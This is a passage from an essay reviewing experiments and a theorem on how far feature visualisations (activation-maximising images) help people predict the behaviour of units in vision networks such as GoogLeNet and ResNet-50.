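A harder task asks people which part of a photograph excites the unit. This should favour maximising images, because they are meant to separate, for example, the feathers from the rest of the bird. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) used this task in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They made two copies of a photograph that strongly excited a unit of GoogLeNet, and in each copy they covered a 90-by-90-pixel square with its average colour. They placed the square where it lowered the activation most in one copy and least in the other. Participants had to choose the copy that excited the unit more.

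The researchers recruited 323 people online and also took the test themselves. Among the online participants, one group had maximising images for reference, another had photographs, a third had five photographs and four maximising images, a fourth had photographs blurred except for the part that affected the unit most, and a fifth had no reference images. The table shows the results alongside those of the earlier experiments.

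| Task | Maximising images | Natural reference images | No reference images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose between photographs, Experiment I | 82% | 92% | close to 50% |
| Choose between photographs, Experiment II | 72% | 91% | not tested |
| The same, with one reference image | 64% | 73% | not tested |
| Choose between covered copies | 68% | 66–67% | 60% |

People who saw reference images of any kind, including the blurred and mixed sets, scored between 66% and 68%. The kinds did not differ significantly from one another, but each was significantly better than no reference images. The maximising images therefore had a utility of about 8 percentage points, compared with roughly 32 in the first experiment. Photographs had done better than maximising images when people could match one bird with another, but here neither did significantly better than the other.

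People could reach 60% without reference images because the photographs contain clues. Two simple rules that ignore the unit each gave the right answer 63% of the time: always choosing the copy in which the main object remains visible, and always choosing the copy whose patch covers the more uniform area, such as blue sky. People who looked at maximising images scored only about 5 points higher than either rule.

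The test may also not have been sensitive enough to reveal a difference. The two researchers who took it knew the purpose of every condition, yet scored only 1 to 6 points better than the online participants. If hardly anyone can do much better than 70%, whichever reference images they see, then good and bad reference images will produce similar scores. A square patch cannot neatly cover a curved edge or a texture that fills the frame, and people did better when the two patches had very different effects on the activation. For one easy unit, the reference images and the photographs all shared what the researchers took to be a combination of yellow and black. Nobody could tell what one of the difficult units responded to from either the reference images or the photographs.

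Zimmermann and colleagues also measured whether participants made the same choices as one another, using a statistic called Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The agreement score is 1 when two people always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as chance would predict. The averages never rose above about 0.40, and people who had seen maximising images were relatively inconsistent. The researchers suggest that people are more used to photographs and so take the same information from them. People would probably have been more consistent if they had all seen the same object in the maximising images, though two people who both see a dog may still disagree about which patch hides more of it.

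### Newer networks and less extreme photographs

Researchers had developed and tuned feature visualisation largely on GoogLeNet, a network from 2014. The 2023 comparison by Zimmermann and colleagues extended the forced choice between photographs to 767 units, most of them chosen at random, across nine networks. The largest networks had more than ten times as many adjustable weights as GoogLeNet, and some had been trained on 400 million images, compared with about one million for GoogLeNet. About thirty people judged each unit. To avoid favouring GoogLeNet, the researchers used a program to set the strength of the diversity term separately for each unit. The program searched for the highest strength at which the synthetic images still excited the unit at least as much as any photograph did.

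None of the newer networks was easier to understand than GoogLeNet. People scored around 80% with natural reference images for every network, and did worse with maximising images for every network tested with both. The researchers didn't test maximising images for vision transformers because they knew of no sound way to make legible ones. People scored significantly higher with maximising images for the adversarially trained ResNet-50 than for any other network except GoogLeNet. This fits the earlier finding that adversarial training makes such images more legible, but photographs were still far more helpful for that network.

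The researchers then used slightly less extreme photographs as the correct answers, for ResNet-50 and for a version of it trained with CLIP's method. In the first experiments, the correct answer came from the very top of the unit's range. Now it came from the 99th percentile, so it still excited the unit more than about 99% of photographs did. The reference images stayed as extreme as before. Accuracy fell almost to chance with maximising images. It also fell sharply with natural reference images, and fell further at the 95th and 85th percentiles.

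This result is probably the most damaging for anyone who uses maximising images to understand a unit's ordinary behaviour. Someone might object that the task had become unfair, because if a unit responds to one thing at the top of its range and to something else below it, no reference image from the top could help. The researchers looked for signs of this in the distribution of activations and found a single peak that tapered off smoothly, with no separate cluster of high values. But a polysemantic unit could respond to cats and cars with overlapping strengths and still produce a single peak, so the objection could still be right. If it is, the extreme images leave out much of what the unit does.

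The maximising image for curve detector 379 was a better guide to the unit's whole range, but the researchers had chosen a family of units they already had reason to think they understood. The 2023 comparison used randomly selected units that nobody had studied beforehand.

People could not easily tell when the maximising images had misled them. Confident answers were more often correct than hesitant ones for almost every network when people saw natural reference images, but for at most two networks when they saw maximising images. Viewers therefore have little reason to trust their own confidence that they have understood a maximising image.

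### What a correct choice reveals about seeing

The forced-choice results show that maximising images carry information about the units, and that ordinary viewers can use it to predict what a unit does. This refutes the pure form of the inkblot view, which implies that the images would not help anyone do this.

But a correct choice does not show that the participant saw an object in the maximising images. Suppose a unit's maximising images contain orange streaks on a green ground, and one photograph shows a tiger in grass while the other shows an office. She can choose the tiger by matching colours, as she might with a fabric swatch, without seeing a tiger or anything else in the streaks. On Wollheim's account, she would have perceived the surface of the images and seen nothing in them.

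A computer program can in fact do the task by comparing images. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (2024), replaced the participants with DreamSim, a program that scores how similar two images look. For each photograph q they calculated

Δ(q) = average similarity of q to the strongly exciting reference images − average similarity of q to the weakly exciting ones

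The program chooses the photograph with the higher Δ. If one photograph has an average similarity of 0.60 to the first set and 0.40 to the second, its Δ is 0.20. If the other has 0.45 and 0.50, its Δ is −0.05, and the program chooses the first photograph. The difference between the two Δs is then converted into a probability of choosing correctly, which is averaged over twenty pairs of photographs to give each unit a graded score.

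With natural reference images, the program's scores correlated at 0.80 with people's scores for the same units. The human scores are somewhat noisy because only about thirty people judged each unit, and the researchers estimated that even a perfect measure would reach only about 0.82. They also used the program to pick out units it predicted people would find especially easy or hard, and new participants' results confirmed the predictions. With maximising images, they reported a correlation of 0.95, but this compared whole networks rather than single units.

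So simply judging overall similarity is enough to explain which units people find easy, though people may be doing more than that. DreamSim is built from networks that can recognise objects, and its makers adjusted it to agree with people's judgements of which images look alike. Two pictures of dogs may count as similar partly because both contain dogs. But we can't infer seeing-in from success in the task, because the program also succeeds and nobody would credit it with the double awareness that Wollheim described.

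Zimmermann and colleagues also scored an untrained version of ResNet-50, using natural reference images. Its units already scored above chance, and judging by the photographs that excited them, they seemed to depend heavily on colour. A score above chance therefore doesn't require the network to have learned any objects. The score rose steeply after the first round of training, then slowly declined. The researchers suspect that the network first learned simple features such as colours and shapes, which people find easy to match, and later replaced some of them with more complicated ones.

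A more direct experiment would remove any recognisable objects from the maximising images while keeping their colours and textures. If people who saw the processed images chose just as well as people who saw the originals, seeing objects would have contributed nothing to the second group's success. If they did clearly worse, the obvious explanation would be that seeing objects helps, though losing plain shapes such as curves could have the same effect.

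### Matching, pointing and describing

Other researchers have looked for tasks in which guessing and elimination help less. In *Feature Visualizations do not sufficiently explain hidden units of Artificial Neural Networks* (2023), Wichmann, Brendel and Klein set participants a matching task with five sets of natural images. They designed it to find the most people could learn about a unit from maximising images, and the title states their conclusion.

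The main experiments in *Capability ≠ Interpretability* used features that sparse autoencoders found in six vision transformers. For each feature, participants saw a maximising image made with MACO, nine photographs that strongly excited the feature, and heatmaps showing where in each photograph it was active. Instead of choosing between two photographs, one group then clicked on the place in a new photograph where they expected the feature to be active, and another group described the feature in a few words.

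In the pointing task, a click on a place with average activation scores 50 and a click on the strongest point scores 100. The median score was 86 for a transformer trained on labelled photographs and 71 for DINOv2, a model of similar size trained without labels. Features that were active in a small area were easier to locate and describe than features spread over much of the image. People felt surest of their descriptions of DINOv2's features but agreed with one another least about them, which is another example of the problem with confidence.

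A viewer can point to a patch of orange as easily as to a tiger, so pointing does not require her to have seen an object. Describing comes closer to requiring this, but the researchers scored each description by how well CLIP matched it to the most active parts of the nine photographs. A description of something that merely accompanies the feature could get a good score. Every participant also saw photographs and heatmaps next to the maximising image, so the results do not show what the maximising image contributed.

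*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) proposes automatic scores for how easily people can find a common theme in a set of example images and for whether the set contains several unrelated themes. It checks these scores against people's judgements in user studies. Such scores can help researchers decide which units to examine first, but they describe only the examples, and a set with one obvious theme may still mislead people about the unit.

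### Different routes to the same answer

These experiments all test what people do with a maximising image. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) instead examined how the network processes one. They point out that if the maximising image for "cat" explains how a network recognises photographs of cats, the network should process the image in much the same way as the photographs. For example, a unit in a middle layer that responds to paws should be active for both.

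They tested this for the output units of GoogLeNet. For each layer, they recorded the activations of all units for two images and calculated how similarly the two images ranked them. They then put the results on a common scale:

score = (V − D) / (S − D)

V is the average similarity between a category's maximising images and its photographs, S is the similarity between two photographs of the same category, and D is the similarity between photographs of different categories. For the category "cat", a score of 1 means that the network processes the maximising image as it would another cat photograph, and a score of 0 means that the image is no closer to cat photographs than a photograph of an aeroplane or a pizza is.

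The score stayed close to 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. The network therefore classifies the maximising image as a cat, but mostly by a different route than it uses for a photograph. One would expect some difference in the earliest layers, because the image may have odd colours and textures, and Geirhos and colleagues accept that this would be harmless. But the difference extends into layers that *Feature Visualization* and related work describe as responding to complex patterns and parts of objects.

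If a viewer sees a cat in such an image and the unit responds to cats, she is right by the two-part standard that treats the unit like the scene before a camera. But the image could be a poor guide to how the network recognises cats. If she noticed that the whiskers were prominent and concluded that the network relies on whiskers in photographs, she would be making a further claim, which this test gives her reason to doubt.

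The test was also limited to one network, one method of making the images, and output units, so it does not measure how well images for units in earlier layers match photographs. VITAL, which makes images whose activations resemble those of photographs, would presumably score better. The researchers stress that passing the test would not by itself make a method trustworthy, just as a clear X-ray does not rule out every illness.

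### What the extremes of a function can guarantee

Geirhos and colleagues also asked whether a better version of feature visualisation could avoid such problems altogether. They answered with mathematics, and gave the method every advantage. They assumed that it finds the very best image for a unit and the very worst, and reports the exact activation for each. Write f(x) for the unit's activation, and suppose that it always lies between 0 and 1, as does the value of every pixel. The viewer then knows

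Φ(f) = (x_min, x_max, f_min, f_max)

where x_min and x_max are the images with the lowest and highest activations, and f_min and f_max are those activations. The viewer may use any rule she likes, however clever, to turn these four facts into a prediction for every other image.

One rule requires no thought. If she predicts the midpoint of f_min and f_max for every image, she can never be wrong by more than half the range, (f_max − f_min)/2. The theorem states that in most cases no rule can guarantee anything better. For any rule D and any unit f, there is another unit f′ of the same general type such that

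Φ(f′) = Φ(f), and the largest error of D on f′ is at least (f′_max − f′_min)/2

The other unit has the same best and worst images and the same activations for them, but on at least one image the viewer's prediction of the unit's activation is wrong by at least half the range.

Two units that see only two pixels show how this can happen. Their activations are

f(x) = 0.9x₁ + 0.1x₂ and g(x) = 0.1x₁ + 0.9x₂

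Units f and g both have their highest activation, 1, when both pixels are fully bright, and their lowest, 0, when both are black. Feature visualisation therefore gives identical results for them. But for an image in which only the first pixel is bright, f gives 0.9 and g gives 0.1. A viewer who predicts 0.5 is wrong by 0.4 in either case, and any other prediction is worse for one of the units. With weights of 0.99 and 0.01, the smallest error she can guarantee for both units grows to 0.49. She cannot tell from the visualisations whether the activation is nearer the top or the bottom of its range, which is roughly the judgement required in the forced-choice task.

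Geirhos and colleagues proved results of this kind for several types of function. It does not help to know that f is a neural network, that it was trained in the usual way to reduce its errors on a set of examples, that it never falls as pixels get brighter, or that it is a weighted sum of more than one pixel, as in the example. The images do guarantee accurate predictions if f is constant or a straight-line function of a single number, because two points determine a straight line.

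Another exception is when the viewer knows a low enough limit on how fast the activation can change as the image changes. She can then reliably tell whether an activation is nearer the maximum or the minimum. Adversarial training pushes networks towards slower change. This may partly explain why people did better with maximising images for the adversarially trained ResNet-50, although such training does not provide the known limit that the theorem requires.

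The result also depends on which images are allowed. In the two-pixel example, each pixel can reach full brightness regardless of the other's brightness, so the best image reveals only that both weights are positive. In the earlier four-pixel example, where every image had length 1, a viewer who knew that the unit was a weighted sum could have read the proportions of the weights from the best image. But units in the intermediate layers of real networks are not weighted sums of pixels, so viewers cannot interpret their images this way.

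The theorem shows that predictions based on maximising images come with no guarantee, but it doesn't show that they usually fail. The error it describes is the largest over all possible images, including noise that no camera would record, and the second unit that causes this error may be one that training would hardly ever produce. The theorem also assumes a single best image, while researchers often make nine varied ones. It is therefore consistent with a score of 82%. Newall's rule concerns what a method reliably conveys in practice, so the fall to near chance at the 99th percentile matters more here than the lack of a mathematical guarantee.

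The theorem is about networks that nobody has tampered with. Geirhos and colleagues also show that someone who controls a network can make its maximising images misleading while leaving its responses to photographs almost unchanged.

### Images as sources of hypotheses

None of these researchers concludes that people should stop making maximising images. Geirhos and colleagues call them a useful tool and recommend them for exploring a network but not for confirming a claim about it. They also repeat the advice in *Feature Visualization* to combine the images with photographs and other methods.

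An unreliable image can still be useful for exploration if it suggests something worth testing, since a wrong suggestion leads only to one failed test. The first image for unit 143 wrongly suggested dogs' heads, but it started the investigation that led to fur. In the naming study of AlexNet, by contrast, the process ended with the viewer's answer.

Anyone who defends maximising images in this way still has to explain why researchers should not start with photographs, which are easier to obtain and gave people better predictions. One possible reason is that the two kinds of image can suggest different things. For unit 379, photographs suggested a clock detector, while the maximising image suggested curves. The 2023 comparison of nine networks gives this some support. For most of the networks, how well people understood a unit from photographs had little connection with how well they understood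 it from maximising images. However, people who saw both kinds in the occlusion experiment did no better than people who saw only one. That experiment tested how well people used a fixed set of images to answer a given question, and nobody seems to have measured which kind leads researchers to more hypotheses that survive testing.

Researchers looking for a hypothesis can also make choices that would be suspect if they were testing one. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) applies the method to a model that predicts activity in regions of the human brain. Across several runs for a region that responds to faces, the image with the clearest face did not have the highest activation. The paper recommends choosing representative images by looking at them. This is sensible if the aim is to find a hypothesis, but an image chosen for its clear face cannot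 serve as evidence that the region responds to faces. The paper also warns against inferring what a region encodes from such extreme images.

Szokalski and Modrzejewski give a recent example of the more cautious practice. One component of their diffusion model is most active at three stages of generating an image. At two of these stages, the maximising images clearly contained a human figure, whichever random numbers the program started from. The researchers then looked at the training images that excited the component and found human figures there too, in various artistic styles. At the remaining stage, the method produced only plain images much like its starting images, so they describe the component as having a single clear meaning at only two of the three stages.
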